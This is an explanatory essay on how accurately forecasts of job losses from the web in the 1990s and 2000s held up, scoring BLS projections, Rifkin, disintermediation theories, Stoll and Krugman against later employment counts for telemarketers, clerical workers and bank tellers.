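# How Well Forecasts of Internet Job Losses from the 1990s and 2000s Held Up

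## How to score a forecast of job loss

As the web spread through American homes and offices in the 1990s and 2000s, economists, consultants, journalists and government statisticians predicted which jobs it would destroy. They expected travel agents to lose out to booking sites, shops to online sellers, newspapers to free news, and office clerks to software or cheaper workers abroad. Those predictions are now old enough to check against employment counts. Checking them is useful because people are now making very similar predictions about artificial intelligence.

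Most of the counts come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that surveys employers and households about work. BLS also publishes ten-year employment projections for several hundred occupations, so some of the forecasts scored here are its own.

### Forecasts, exposure and projections

A forecast of job loss is a claim that a particular group of jobs will shrink, and it can turn out to be true or false. An example would be "Half of all travel agents will be gone by 2010."

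Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. It doesn't measure whether employers will buy the technology, whether customers will accept it, or whether a cheaper service will attract enough new customers to raise employment. People often read exposure scores as forecasts anyway. For example, the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne took advice from machine-learning experts, labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, worked out which traits went with the label, and used those traits to score 702 occupations. The scores were based on judgments about what machines could do, but Atalay (2020), in *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?*, describes them as the probability of losing the jobs to automation within a decade or two. Scores of offshorability, meaning how easily a job could move to another country, are easy to misread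 in the same way.

A projection is an estimate that follows from stated assumptions. In *Occupational employment projections to 2020*, the BLS economists Lockard and Wolf (2012) projected that total US employment would grow from 143.1 million in 2010 to 163.5 million in 2020, assuming that unemployment would fall from 9.6 percent to 5.2 percent. An older edition of BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter in the agency's handbook of methods, lists other assumptions, such as no major war and no marked change in the average workweek. So a projection can miss because of the timing of a recession, and such a miss is little evidence of whether the analysts understood the technology.

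Atalay compared BLS's projected growth rates for 2010–20 with two other measures across occupations. The correlation was −0.31 with Frey and Osborne's automation scores and −0.30 with offshorability scores. If all three measured the same thing, the correlations would be close to −1.

### Four tests and four verdicts

A forecast of job loss can be scored on direction, size, timing and cause. Did employment in the group move the way the forecaster expected, by roughly the predicted amount and by roughly the predicted date? And did the technology that the forecaster blamed cause the losses, or did something else?

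The size of a forecast's error is hard to judge because there is no agreed standard for a good forecast. In *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, Rosenthal (1997) gives the example of an occupation that grew by 20 percent when BLS had projected 10 or 30 percent. He sees no way to call either projection good or bad in itself, so he proposes that an error matters only if people would have decided differently had they known the true figure. By that rule, a forecast that an occupation will shrink by 40 percent is good enough if it shrinks by 50, since a student choosing a career would avoid it in either case. To compare occupations of different sizes, BLS relies mainly on the absolute percent error, which is the gap between the projected and actual numbers divided by the actual number.

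A forecast of job loss has held up if it got the direction, size and timing right and if the technology caused a good part of the loss. If the jobs disappeared for some other reason, the number may still be right, but it is a poor guide to how the next technology will affect jobs, and the verdict must include that caveat.

Many forecasts are only partly right because they get the direction right but the size or date wrong. In 1984, BLS analysts expected word-processing equipment to reduce the need for typists. Rosenthal reports that it did, but by more than they had allowed for. A forecast is wrong if employment moved in the opposite direction or a predicted collapse never happened.

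Some forecasts cannot be scored. "The internet will cut out the middleman" is compatible with a 5 percent or a 95 percent fall in the number of travel agents, in 1999 or in 2049. It cannot be confirmed or contradicted with employment figures, and anyone who counts it as correct because travel agencies later closed is filling in the missing number and date. Words such as "could", "at risk" and "up to" also make a forecast hard to score. A scorable forecast needs an identifiable group of jobs, a direction, at least a rough amount ("most" is enough) and a date. In 2012 Google's cofounder Sergey Brin predicted that self-driving cars would be widely available within five years, so anyone could mark the prediction wrong in 2017. A forecast of "within a decade or two" is safer for the forecaster because critics have to wait twenty years to do the same.

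### How BLS builds an occupational projection

BLS starts with the whole economy and works down to single occupations in six linked steps, according to its *Employment Projections Methods Overview*. Analysts first estimate the future labor force by multiplying the Census Bureau's population projection for each age, sex, race and ethnic group by the share of that group they expect to be working or looking for work. They then use the labor force estimate in a model of the national economy to project GDP ten years ahead. The model always arrives at full employment in the target year. The current edition of BLS's *Employment Projections* justifies this on the ground that people use the results to plan careers and training, for which lasting changes matter more than the business cycle.

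Next, the analysts divide GDP among products according to what households, firms, governments and foreign buyers are expected to buy, and trace each product back through its suppliers to get an output figure for every industry. Car sales, for example, raise output in steel mills as well as in car plants. They then use each industry's output, wages, prices and a time trend that stands in for technical change to estimate the hours of work it will need, and convert those hours into jobs.

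Only then do occupations come in. Every industry has a staffing pattern, the percentage of its jobs that belongs to each occupation. Analysts adjust those percentages for the changes they expect, and then add up across industries:

jobs in an occupation = sum over all industries of (jobs in the industry × the occupation's share of that industry)

The Postal Service shows how the two parts combine. For 2010–20, Lockard and Wolf report projected declines of 27.7 percent for postal employment as a whole, 12.0 percent for mail carriers and 48.5 percent for mail sorters. The industry would keep 72.3 percent of its jobs, and carriers would keep 88.0 percent of theirs. Dividing 88.0 by 72.3 gives 1.22, so the analysts must have expected the carriers' share of postal jobs to rise by about 22 percent. The same calculation for sorters gives 0.71, a drop in share of about 29 percent, because sorting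 machines were improving.

Analysts' views about a technology such as the web affect the projections mainly through these shares. The older handbook states that the exact percentage reflects the judgment of the analyst who studies the occupation, and it classes any change of 28 percent or more as large. Veneri (1997) found that these shares were the biggest source of error in the occupational projections for 1984–95.

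### The baseline: simple extrapolation

A forecast can look impressive merely because a trend continued. It helps to know what someone with no insight at all would have said, and simple extrapolation supplies that. It assumes that the next decade's growth will equal the last decade's:

next decade's level = today's level × (today's level ÷ the level ten years ago)

Suppose an occupation had 50,000 jobs ten years ago and has 40,000 now. The ratio is 0.8, so the formula gives 40,000 × 0.8 = 32,000 jobs ten years from now. The percentage fall stays at 20%, so the number of jobs lost falls from 10,000 to 8,000.

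BLS tests its own projections against a baseline of this kind, which it calls the naïve model. To check the GDP projections it made from 2006, BLS (2018) extended the average growth rate of the previous ten years to 2016. For occupations, it has little choice but to use such a baseline because, as BLS explains, every comparable set of projections derives in some way from its own.

### Traps in the counts

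An employment count gives the net change in jobs but not the number of people dismissed. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which reprints BLS figures, shows telemarketer jobs falling from 67,400 in 2024 to a projected 52,500 in 2034, but still with 6,500 openings a year because people leave the work so often. An occupation like that can shrink without layoffs if employers hire fewer replacements. Scoring a forecast of mass layoffs therefore requires different evidence from scoring a forecast of fewer jobs.

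An occupation count covers people who do a given job, wherever they work, while an industry count covers everyone in a type of business. Atalay notes that reservation and ticket agents made up 13.9 percent of jobs in scheduled air transportation in 2019. If the web had eliminated all of those jobs, the industry count would have dropped by about a seventh, and a strong year for air travel could have hidden much of that drop. A prediction about ticket agents should therefore be scored with the occupation count, and one about newspaper companies with the industry count.

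BLS's payroll survey, the main source for industry jobs, omits the self-employed, workers in private households and most farm workers, so BLS uses a household survey to count them. This matters for travel agents and journalists in particular. A travel agent who leaves an agency to work alone from home disappears from the payroll figures while doing the same work. The household survey also counts people, while the payroll survey counts jobs, so someone with two jobs appears once in the first and can appear twice in the second.

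Surveys of employers and surveys of individuals can give very different job counts. For 2000, BLS's employer survey counted 461,890 telemarketers, according to *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The household survey counted 104,000, according to the *Employed full time* series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The household figure leaves out part-timers, which must explain some of the gap. But BLS's *The 2002–12 National Employment Matrix Structure* also reports large differences for identical occupations, and attributes them to asking employers in one case and individuals in the other. For 2024, Data USA's *Telemarketers* page gives 27,458 people, well under half of BLS's 67,400. Mixing these sources can produce a fall of 35 percent (from 104,000 to 67,400) or 94 percent (from 461,890 to 27,458), and neither is a valid measure of job loss.

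Finally, the occupation and industry categories change over time. BLS adopted a new classification of occupations for its 2000–10 projections, which broke the historical series, and a new classification of industries for 2002–12. The occupation codes changed again in 2010 and 2018. When BLS checked its projections for 2012–22, it kept only the occupations whose codes matched one to one. The problem is worst for new kinds of work. *Implementing the 2010 Standard Occupational Classification in the Occupational Employment Statistics* (Watson 2013) lists web developers among the occupations that first had published figures in the employer survey's May 2012 estimates, roughly two decades after the web began. Official figures can therefore show the jobs a technology destroys years before they have a category for the jobs it creates.

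### A worked case: telemarketers

In *Data for occupations not covered in detail*, a page of its career guide, BLS counted 290,700 telemarketers in 2010 and projected 21,500 more by 2020, a rise of 7 percent. Atalay points out that the number instead fell by almost half by 2019. CollegeGrad's *Telemarketers* page, which reuses BLS material, puts the 2020 number at 119,700, which is 59 percent below 2010.

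The projection was wrong on direction. On size, BLS expected 312,200 and the count was 119,700, an absolute percent error of 161 percent. On timing, the pandemic does not excuse the projection, although the target year was the pandemic's first and BLS had assumed full employment. *Inside the decline of sales occupations* (Rieley 2020) gives a BLS count of 167,700 for 2018, when unemployment was low, and that was already a fall of 42 percent.

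The cause of job losses is harder to score. Rieley, a BLS economist, attributes the loss of telemarketing jobs partly to advertising on the web and social media, which reaches more people and can target their interests. He also cites caller ID, which lets people screen calls, and the National Do Not Call Registry, the federal list of numbers that telemarketers may not call. The careers publisher Vault adds the movement of call-center jobs overseas. Only web advertising is plainly displacement by the internet, because a new technology took over the selling. The registry and caller ID stopped calls from getting through, and the jobs that moved overseas still existed.

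The dates help a little in identifying the cause. The registry opened in June 2003, but the employer count had already dropped 9 percent, from 461,890 in 2000 to 419,740 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, though there was a recession in between. The decline was also steeper after 2010 (59 percent) than in the decade before (roughly 37 percent), when the registry was new. This is evidence against the registry as the main cause, at least in the later years, but it doesn't help separate the effect of web advertising from that of caller ID. A 2010 forecast that online ads would halve telemarketing jobs by 2020 would therefore score well on direction, size and timing, but get only partial credit on cause.

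The BLS projection was wrong, and simple extrapolation would have done better. From 461,890 in 2000 and 290,700 in 2010, the formula gives about 183,000 for 2020, which is 53 percent too high. The two starting figures aren't quite comparable, because the 2000 count omits the self-employed and people who solicit donations. Including them would raise the 2000 figure and lower the extrapolation, bringing it closer to what happened. One occupation proves little about BLS's record. Atalay chose telemarketers as an example of a miss, and he thinks the projections generally perform well.

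BLS later reversed the direction of its projection. Rieley's article projected that the number of telemarketers would fall by 16.6 percent between 2018 and 2028, to 139,800. By 2024 the number had already fallen to 67,400, so this later projection scores as right in direction but wrong in size. For it to be accurate, the number would have to more than double in the remaining four years.

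## What was predicted as the web spread, 1993 to 2001

The telemarketer projection was easy to check because BLS had named an occupation, a number and a year. Few people who wrote about the web in its first years were that specific. Most made general claims about work, middlemen and the economy, and other writers based forecasts for particular trades on those claims.

### What most predictions were about

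Job loss was a minor theme at first. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani (2002) collected 244 predictions that the American press printed between 1993 and 1995. Their sources included the New York Times, Wired, Newsweek and Time. They also used *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, because the press mentioned it often. Book and Frontani sorted the predictions into nine themes. The economy theme includes predictions about online shopping and the end of cash. The professions theme covers medical care for sick and disabled people, easier reporting for journalists, entertainment and new places to work. None of the nine themes or their subheadings is about job loss.

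Researchers at the same university, Elon, later built a much larger archive, the *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. It holds more than 4,200 statements that about 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. Its catalogers did give employment its own heading, one of nine under "economic structures", next to gambling and e-cash.

Both collections may understate how much people worried. According to Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*, the catalogers filed each statement under a single heading even if it suited several, so some predictions of job loss are probably under shopping or e-commerce. The sources also favored enthusiasts, so a shop assistant who feared for her job had little chance of getting into the archive. Book and Frontani note, for example, that Wired hired experts to write about other experts and often about themselves.

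Expertise may not have helped the forecasters much. Book and Frontani cite a study in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to correctly predict whether a technology would succeed.

### Rifkin and the end of work

The starkest forecast came from Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer and campaigner, who argued in *The End of Work* (1995) that the number of jobs had begun a long and unavoidable decline. He expected computers, robots and telecommunications to replace people in manufacturing, retail, finance, transportation, farming and government. The web was at most a small part of his forecast.

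He was more specific in a Mother Jones article the same year, which is in Elon University's archive. He named occupations "destined for virtual extinction", including secretaries and other office clerks, bank tellers, salesclerks, telephone operators, librarians, factory workers and middle managers. He also wrote that as many as 90 million jobs in a US labor force of 124 million were "potentially vulnerable" to automation.

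Economists' standard answer to such fears was that machines had pushed people off farms and later out of factories, and each time a growing sector had taken them in, most recently services. Rifkin replied that computers were now replacing service workers too. He expected some new jobs in what he called the knowledge sector, and some from new markets abroad, but far too few for the people who would need them. In a passage that Elon University also preserves, he argued that new products wouldn't help either, because nearly workerless factories would make them and companies with tiny, highly skilled staffs would sell them. His organization, the Foundation on Economic Trends, presents retraining as a delusion, arguing that the jobs people would train for don't exist.

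The argument depends on demand staying roughly constant. When a machine makes something cheaper to produce, customers save money or owners make larger profits, and much of that money is spent on other things, including work that machines do badly. Rifkin worried mainly that demand would fall. In Elon University's extracts, he asks who will buy the flood of products if masses of people are out of work. He gave much less weight to the possibility that cheaper products would create enough spending elsewhere to keep people employed.

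His main claim was about net job loss, so total employment is the right test, and he got the direction wrong. The US economy had 143.1 million jobs in 2010, the starting point for Lockard and Wolf's projection, even though unemployment was 9.6 percent that year. His figure of 124 million counted people rather than jobs, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a steady decline over fifteen years would show up in either count.

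Rifkin's figure of 90 million jobs, 73 percent of the labor force, can't be scored. He gave no date, and the words "as many as" and "potentially" make it an estimate of how many jobs were exposed, not how many would be lost. He also listed occupations he expected to disappear almost entirely, again without a date. Telephone operators have since nearly disappeared, while salesclerks and factory workers still number in the millions. Without a deadline, Rifkin can always say that the rest will follow. strategy+business' *The End of Work Revisited* reports that he was making the same case years later.

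### Cutting out the middleman

The prediction that the web would remove middlemen had better theory behind it, older than the web itself. In *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986) examined the cost of coordination, which includes finding a supplier, comparing prices, agreeing terms and checking that the goods arrive. A company avoids much of this cost if it makes a part itself, with managers giving the orders, which they called a hierarchy. But a specialist supplier could often make the part for less, so if computers lower the cost of coordination, buying the part becomes the better choice more often.

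Malone and colleagues said their most surprising prediction was that companies would come to rely more on markets and less on internal decisions. They published a journal version, *Electronic markets and electronic hierarchies*, in 1987. Neither version gives a date or an amount for the shift, and the theory implies little about jobs. If a carmaker starts buying headlights instead of making them, the work moves to the supplier, and someone may also find work matching carmakers with suppliers.

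Popular writers went further, reasoning that if the network could do the searching and comparing, buyers and sellers would no longer need to pay anyone else to do it. Bill Gates, then head of Microsoft, described "friction-free capitalism" in *The Road Ahead* (1995). Don Tapscott, a Canadian business writer, made disintermediation, the removal of middlemen, one of the main themes of *The Digital Economy* (1996). Negroponte expected that people would soon be buying books and newspapers directly over the internet.

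Gates thought the network itself would become the universal middleman, which is an odder idea than the slogan suggests. Amazon can be read as proof that he was right, or as proof that he was wrong if he meant that producers would sell directly. His forecasts of devices were much more specific. Quartz credits him with describing, in 1995, a pocket-sized device that would store photographs, receive messages and display maps.

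None of the three said how many middlemen would lose their jobs or by what year, so their general claim can't be scored. Negroponte's remark about books comes closest, because "soon" is at least a rough date. He was right. Amazon opened its online bookstore in 1995 and sold $148 million worth of books in 1997.

Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield (1995) soon objected, in *Intermediaries and Cybermediaries*, that networks would probably strengthen traditional middlemen and also bring in new ones, whom they called cybermediaries. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that buying a lamp straight from the factory costs a shopper $10 in time and trouble, while buying it through a shop costs $7, counting both the shop's dealings with the factory and the shopper's dealings with the shop. If the web halves all these costs, the shop is still cheaper, at $3.50 against $5. The direct route would become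 cheaper only if its cost fell by more than 65 percent while the shop's fell by half. A new online seller might also be cheaper than either.

*Cybermediaries in Electronic Marketspace* (Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield, 1998) repeated the 1995 article's argument. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Classic Article on "Cybermediaries"*, ranks the 1995 article among the most prescient about online intermediaries. It did get the direction right, since search engines, booking sites and marketplaces all became large businesses. Its forecast about traditional middlemen, such as travel agents, held up less well. The article is also of limited use for judging employment, because a new middleman may handle the same sales with far fewer people, so most of the jobs can disappear even when the middleman's role survives.

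*The Impact of Electronic Commerce on the Efficiency of the Economy* (1999), published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated how large the effect could be. It used US consumer spending for 1992 and assumed that producers sold directly to customers every kind of good or service that some people already bought online. These made up about $1.1 trillion of spending, 27 percent of the total. Shops would have lost only 9.6 percent of their income from margins, the difference between what they pay for goods and what they charge. This was because most of the $1.1 trillion went on services such as medical care, banking, telephone service and insurance, which had never been sold through shops.

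They then assumed that half of all high-margin goods, such as shoes, jewelry and women's clothing, would go the same way. This removed another 15 percent, for a total loss of 25 percent of retail services and 14 percent of wholesale services. The analysts considered these assumptions extreme.

The scenario gives a size but no date, so it isn't a forecast. It is still more useful than the slogans because it puts a rough limit on how much retailing direct selling could replace. Even under assumptions the analysts considered extreme, three-quarters of retail services survived. The analysts also pointed out that online sellers of books and CDs were themselves middlemen competing with shops, a point many later writers missed.

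### First attempts to count the jobs

*The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry and colleagues, 1998), the US Commerce Department's first study of the subject, predicted a shift in the kind of work people did. Online sales would need few store staff but more programmers, designers and customer service workers. Travel agents, insurance agents and stockbrokers would lose routine order-taking and do more complicated work instead, which could happen whether their numbers rose or fell. The study was more definite about shops, correctly predicting that they would remain the main way to buy goods "for many years to come".

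The figures in the study came from other agencies. BLS expected the number of computer engineers, scientists and systems analysts to rise from 874,000 in 1996 to 1.8 million in 2006, and the number of people in less skilled jobs, such as computer operators, to fall from 481,000 to 342,000. Both projections are specific enough to check. The Department of Transportation's estimate that "up to" 15 million people might be telecommuting within a decade is not, because any number below 15 million would satisfy it.

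The following year the OECD addressed employment directly in a chapter called *Electronic Commerce, Jobs and Skills* (1999). It thought the effect so far could only be very small. From company filings, it estimated that US internet firms employed at least 123,000 people on work related to electronic commerce, about 0.1 percent of American jobs. A consultancy's model put the net gain in four European countries at 173,000 jobs, almost 60 percent of them in firms that supplied the online sellers or otherwise benefited indirectly.

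Other estimates in the chapter show how uncertain even counts of existing jobs were. One study put internet-related employment at 0.6 percent of the US workforce in 1996, roughly six times the OECD's share for electronic commerce. The New York Times reported 105,771 "new media" jobs in the New York area alone in 1997, close to the OECD's minimum for the whole country. These estimates used different definitions, and the same problem made the net effect hard to forecast. People could name the jobs at risk but couldn't agree on which new jobs to count.

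The OECD's analysts expected travel agents, retail and postal services to be "particularly hard-hit" during the transition, but they did not say how large the losses would be or give dates for the transition. They mentioned the 25 percent retail scenario again and described it as a set of "guesstimates". US retail had 21.6 million jobs in 1996, so a proportional loss would have been 5.4 million. The analysts declined to make that calculation, saying that the staffing needs of online and ordinary retailers should be investigated first.

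The OECD's analysts also had a near precedent in France, which had put millions of Minitel terminals, small screens connected to the telephone network, into homes from the early 1980s. By 1994 a fifth of French households had one, and 1.2 million households bought something through it that year, compared with 800,000 American households that bought something over the internet. Most estimates of the jobs Minitel had created ran between 12,000 and 20,000, and people researchers interviewed thought that gains and losses roughly balanced. The analysts warned against assuming the same for the internet, which was international and had grown up in deregulated markets. The warning was reasonable, but it left them without a past case to base an estimate on.

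Finnish banks had already cut more than a third of their jobs between 1984 and 1996 as they moved customers onto electronic payments. Much of this happened before the public had access to the web, and OECD analysts acknowledged that deregulation and cost-cutting made the effect of electronic commerce especially hard to isolate in banking.

### The skeptics

Some writers thought the whole subject was overblown. Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, published "The Internet? Bah!" in Newsweek on February 27, 1995. Poynter (2015) republished a commentary that calls the column "breathtakingly off target". Stoll mocked Negroponte's prediction about books and newspapers. On shopping, in a passage reproduced in *Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana* (1995), he asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the entire internet did in a month. His explanation was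 that the internet had no trustworthy way to send money and no salespeople.

His observation about the mall was sound. Three years later, Margherio and colleagues still put online sales below 1 percent of retail. His mistake was to treat the obstacles to online shopping as permanent. Payment was a real problem, and the OECD cites a fraud-detection firm whose clients estimated in 1997 that 39 percent of online orders were fraudulent. But many companies had a strong financial reason to solve that problem, and they did. Many customers also turned out to be content to shop without salespeople.

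Stoll's forecast about offices held up better. Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* quotes him doubting that working from home would replace offices, because he thought isolation would weaken loyalty. The pandemic sent many office workers home in 2020, but most companies that had offices kept them.

The economist Paul Krugman argued more carefully but made an equally famous wrong forecast. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a column for the magazine Red Herring, Krugman (1998) looked back at a 1967 book in which the futurist Herman Kahn listed 100 innovations he considered very likely by 2000. By Krugman's count, only about a third had arrived. Kahn had also expected a 30-hour week and 13 weeks of vacation. Krugman concluded that people overestimate technology, and that the late 1990s were an age of "technological disappointment".

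Krugman checked how similar predictions had turned out, as a careful forecaster should. But by his own count, the innovations that had arrived were mainly in information processing, where Kahn had foreseen home computers that could search databases and send messages. Krugman applied the failure rate of predictions such as undersea cities and new power sources to the field where most of the successful forecasts had been made.

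He ended the column by predicting that the growth of the internet would slow drastically, because "most people have nothing to say to each other". This was an attack on Metcalfe's law, which holds that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its users, so ten times as many users means about a hundred times as many connections. He also predicted that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had, and that the number of jobs for IT specialists would grow more slowly and then fall.

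Krugman's prediction about growth was wrong. Margherio and colleagues had reported that some experts expected a billion people online by 2005, which is about what happened. His comparison with the fax machine gave a date but didn't specify what to measure, so the verdict depends on the measure used. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives him no credit for the first claim but finds the second more interesting. Productivity is the obvious measure, and Krugman had used it himself when he predicted a sharp drop in 1998. Econlib (2010) notes that productivity growth didn't fall. Econlib (2014) quotes his later admission that he had doubted a productivity boom and "was wrong, OK?"

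His forecast most directly about jobs was that the number of IT specialists would fall, while the official projection was that the number of computer engineers, scientists and systems analysts would double. Employment in computer occupations did fall after the dot-com crash of 2001, so he looked right for a year or two, but by the middle of the decade it had passed its old peak. He was also wrong about the cause. He had expected progress in computing to slow down, but people lost those jobs because the companies that had hired them collapsed.

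## Clerical work: forecasts and outcomes since the 1990s

Rifkin's 1995 list of occupations close to extinction included secretaries, other office clerks and bank tellers. BLS economists expected most of these jobs to survive and many to grow in number. Braddock (1999) projected in *Occupational employment projections to 2008* that administrative support jobs, as BLS then called clerical work, would grow from 24.5 million in 1998 to 26.7 million in 2008.

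BLS projected that clerical employment would grow by 9.0 percent in the decade to 2008, compared with 14.4 percent for all jobs, so the clerical share of employment would slip from 17.4 to 16.6 percent. Clerical jobs had grown by 9.9 percent over the previous ten years. At that rate there would have been 26.9 million in 2008, so BLS was in effect assuming that the group as a whole would keep growing at about the same pace.

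The forecasts for particular occupations took more judgment. Braddock thought technology would do the least harm to jobs with a lot of contact with people, and projected 305,000 more receptionists and information clerks. Teacher assistants, whom BLS then counted as clerical workers, were projected to gain 375,000 jobs, about a sixth of the projected growth in clerical work. Braddock expected office automation to reduce the number of typists and bookkeeping clerks, and cited the web as a reason to expect more computer specialists.

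### How the earlier projections had done

In two earlier sets of projections, BLS underestimated the growth of clerical work as a whole and overestimated the number of typists. It projected that clerical employment would grow by 10.5 percent from 1984 to 1995, but it grew by 20.5 percent. For 1988–2000, BLS projected growth of 11.9 percent, but Alpert and Auyer (2003) found in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* that the actual figure was 15.8 percent.

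BLS's worst forecasts were for typists. It expected their number to rise by 3.5 percent between 1984 and 1995, but the number fell by 28.1 percent. In its next set of projections, BLS expected a fall of 6.2 percent between 1988 and 2000, but the actual fall was 51.1 percent, from 985,000 to 482,000.

Alpert and Auyer traced such errors by recalculating each projection twice, once with actual industry sizes and once with actual staffing patterns. If BLS had known the true size of every industry in 2000 but kept its projected staffing patterns, its typist figure would have been 129 percent too high. If it had known the true staffing patterns but kept its projected industry sizes, the error would have been 12 percent. The typist error therefore came mainly from overestimating how many typists each industry would employ, rather than from misjudging industry size.

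The same exercise makes BLS's best results look less impressive. BLS projected 290,000 file clerks for 2000 and counted 290,000. But the projection would have been 12 percent off with the true industry sizes and 11 percent off with the true staffing patterns, so it matched because two errors canceled out. The projection for bank tellers missed by only 1.6 percent, but it also combined two larger errors, of 18 and 15 percent. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the analysts understood how technology would affect the job.

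The analysts also overestimated how much automation would reduce the need for factory operators and laborers, and underestimated its effect on secretaries, stenographers and typists. Their projection for 2000 was more than a million jobs too high for those last three occupations combined.

### What happened after 1998

The table compares Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projections for the main clerical occupations with what happened to employment in them. The figures for 1988–2000 come from Alpert and Auyer, and the 1998 counts and projections to 2008 come from Braddock. The 2025 counts come from *Occupations with the largest job declines*, a list of the thirty occupations that BLS expects to lose the most jobs by 2035.

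| Occupation | Projected, 1988–2000 | Actual, 1988–2000 | Projected, 1998–2008 | Jobs in 1998 | Jobs in 2025 | Change, 1998–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processors | −6.2% | −51.1% | −20.4% | 459,000 | 40,400 | −91% |
| General secretaries | +13.2% | −2.0% | 0.0% | 2,690,000 | 1,889,800 | −30% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | +0.9% | −5.6% | −3.9% | 2,078,000 | 1,532,400 | −26% |
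| Receptionists and information clerks | +39.8% | +64.5% | +23.6% | 1,293,000 | 947,500 | −27% |
| Data entry keyers | −5.6% | +4.2% | +9.0% | 435,000 | 131,800 | −70% |
| Order clerks | −1.5% | +28.7% | +4.6% | 362,000 | 78,900 | −78% |
| File clerks | +10.2% | +10.2% | +9.6% | 272,000 | not listed | – |
| Switchboard operators | +24.3% | −11.4% | −13.9% | 214,000 | not listed | – |
| Bank tellers | +4.6% | +6.2% | −5.5% | 560,000 | 339,200 | −39% |

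The last column covers 27 years, but the 1999 projections covered only ten, so a fall by 2025 doesn't prove that a projection for 2008 was wrong. The 1998 figure for general secretaries included executive secretaries, but the 2025 figure leaves them out because the classification changed in 2000, so the true fall was smaller than 30 percent. The 2025 list contains only occupations that BLS expects to shrink, so the table isn't a fair sample of clerical work.

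The group as a whole did shrink, however, by roughly a fifth between 1998 and 2025, while total employment rose by a fifth, from 140.5 million to 170.3 million. It had about 23.3 million jobs in 1998, not counting teacher assistants, whom the modern group excludes. In August 2026 BLS projected that office and administrative support would lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major group. That is a fall of 4.0 percent, which implies about 18.8 million jobs in 2025. Other changes in the categories make the comparison between 1998 and 2025 approximate, but they would have to be enormous to turn the fall into a rise.

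Braddock's projection for the group was in the wrong direction over the long run, but the break in the series makes it hard to say whether it was also wrong for 2008. Someone who trained for office work in 1999 because of the projection would have spent much of their career in a shrinking field, so the error mattered by Rosenthal's rule.

Among individual occupations, the projections for typists and bookkeeping clerks were the most accurate. BLS expected both to decline, and they did. By 2025 typing had almost disappeared as a separate job. The projection for general secretaries was partly right, because BLS expected their long growth to end but didn't foresee a decline. The occupation is still shrinking, and lost 31,030 jobs, or 1.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to BLS survey data reported by the Daily Herald. That was slightly faster than the average since 1998.

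The number of receptionists at first seemed to support Braddock's idea that contact with people protects a job. It rose by 64.5 percent between 1988 and 2000, well above the projected 39.8 percent. In *Toil and Technology*, Bessen (2015) used receptionists as an example of jobs that automation creates. He pointed out that automated phone systems had reduced the number of switchboard operators but increased the number of receptionists, who took over the work of dealing with people. By 2025, however, there were 27 percent fewer receptionists than in 1998, so contact with people protected the job only for some years.

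### Office computers or the web?

The counts alone can't show why typing jobs disappeared, but the timing of the losses rules out some causes. BLS counted 985,000 typists in 1988, 662,000 in 1995 and 482,000 in 2000. About a third of the typing jobs lost between 1988 and 2025 were gone by 1995, when few offices used the web, and more than half were gone by 2000. The main cause in those years must have been the office computer, which let managers type and correct their own letters.

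The number of typists fell by about 9 percent a year after 2000, compared with about 6 percent a year before. Email and online forms may explain the faster decline, since they often remove the need for a typed letter. Better software could also explain it, and the counts don't distinguish between the two explanations. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, BLS currently attributes the decline to other workers taking over the typing and to machine learning automating it.

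The web also caused little of the decline in switchboard operators. BLS projected that their number would grow by 29.1 percent between 1984 and 1995 and by 24.3 percent between 1988 and 2000, but it fell both times because of automated phone systems. In 1999 Braddock projected a decline instead, of 13.9 percent by 2008, which fitted the trend. Neither switchboard operators nor file clerks appear on the 2025 list, so BLS expects each occupation to lose fewer than about 13,200 jobs by 2035. That could mean that few of these jobs are left, but the list doesn't give the number remaining, so we can't judge whether the 1999 projections got the size of the change right for either occupation.

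Data entry keyers and order clerks, by contrast, survived the arrival of the office computer, but their numbers fell sharply after 2000. The number of data entry keyers rose from 452,000 in 1988 to 471,000 in 2000, and the number of order clerks from 293,000 to 377,000. BLS had projected that the number of keyers would fall before 2000, but it rose. In 1999 BLS projected growth, shortly before the number began to fall.

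One would expect this timing if the web was responsible. Much of the work in both jobs was typing in what a customer had written on a form or said over the phone. When customers fill in a web page, they do that typing themselves. A 1999 forecast that the web would eliminate most order clerk jobs would have been right about the direction of the change and probably about its cause.

The evidence that the web caused these declines is still circumstantial. According to TechInformed, BLS now attributes the decline in data entry to a mixture of AI, machine learning, data capture on mobile devices and software that reads text from scanned pages. Employers also sent some data entry work abroad. Part of the fall in the number of order clerks may come from the change of classification in 2000, if BLS now counts some people who take orders as customer service representatives.

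The data don't distinguish the web's effect on secretarial jobs from the effects of other office technology. Secretaries typed letters, answered phones, kept calendars and booked travel. Word processors, voicemail, email and booking sites took over parts of that work during the same twenty years or so, often on the same computer. National job counts combine offices that adopted these tools at different times and in different combinations. Separating out the web's effect would require comparing otherwise similar offices that went online in different years.

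### Bank tellers

Bank tellers have become the standard example of a job that survived a machine built to replace it. The first American cash machine appeared in 1969, according to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, and banks began installing them much faster in the mid-1990s. The machines handed out cash and took deposits, two of a teller's most common tasks. The number of tellers still rose from 522,000 in 1988 to 555,000 in 2000.

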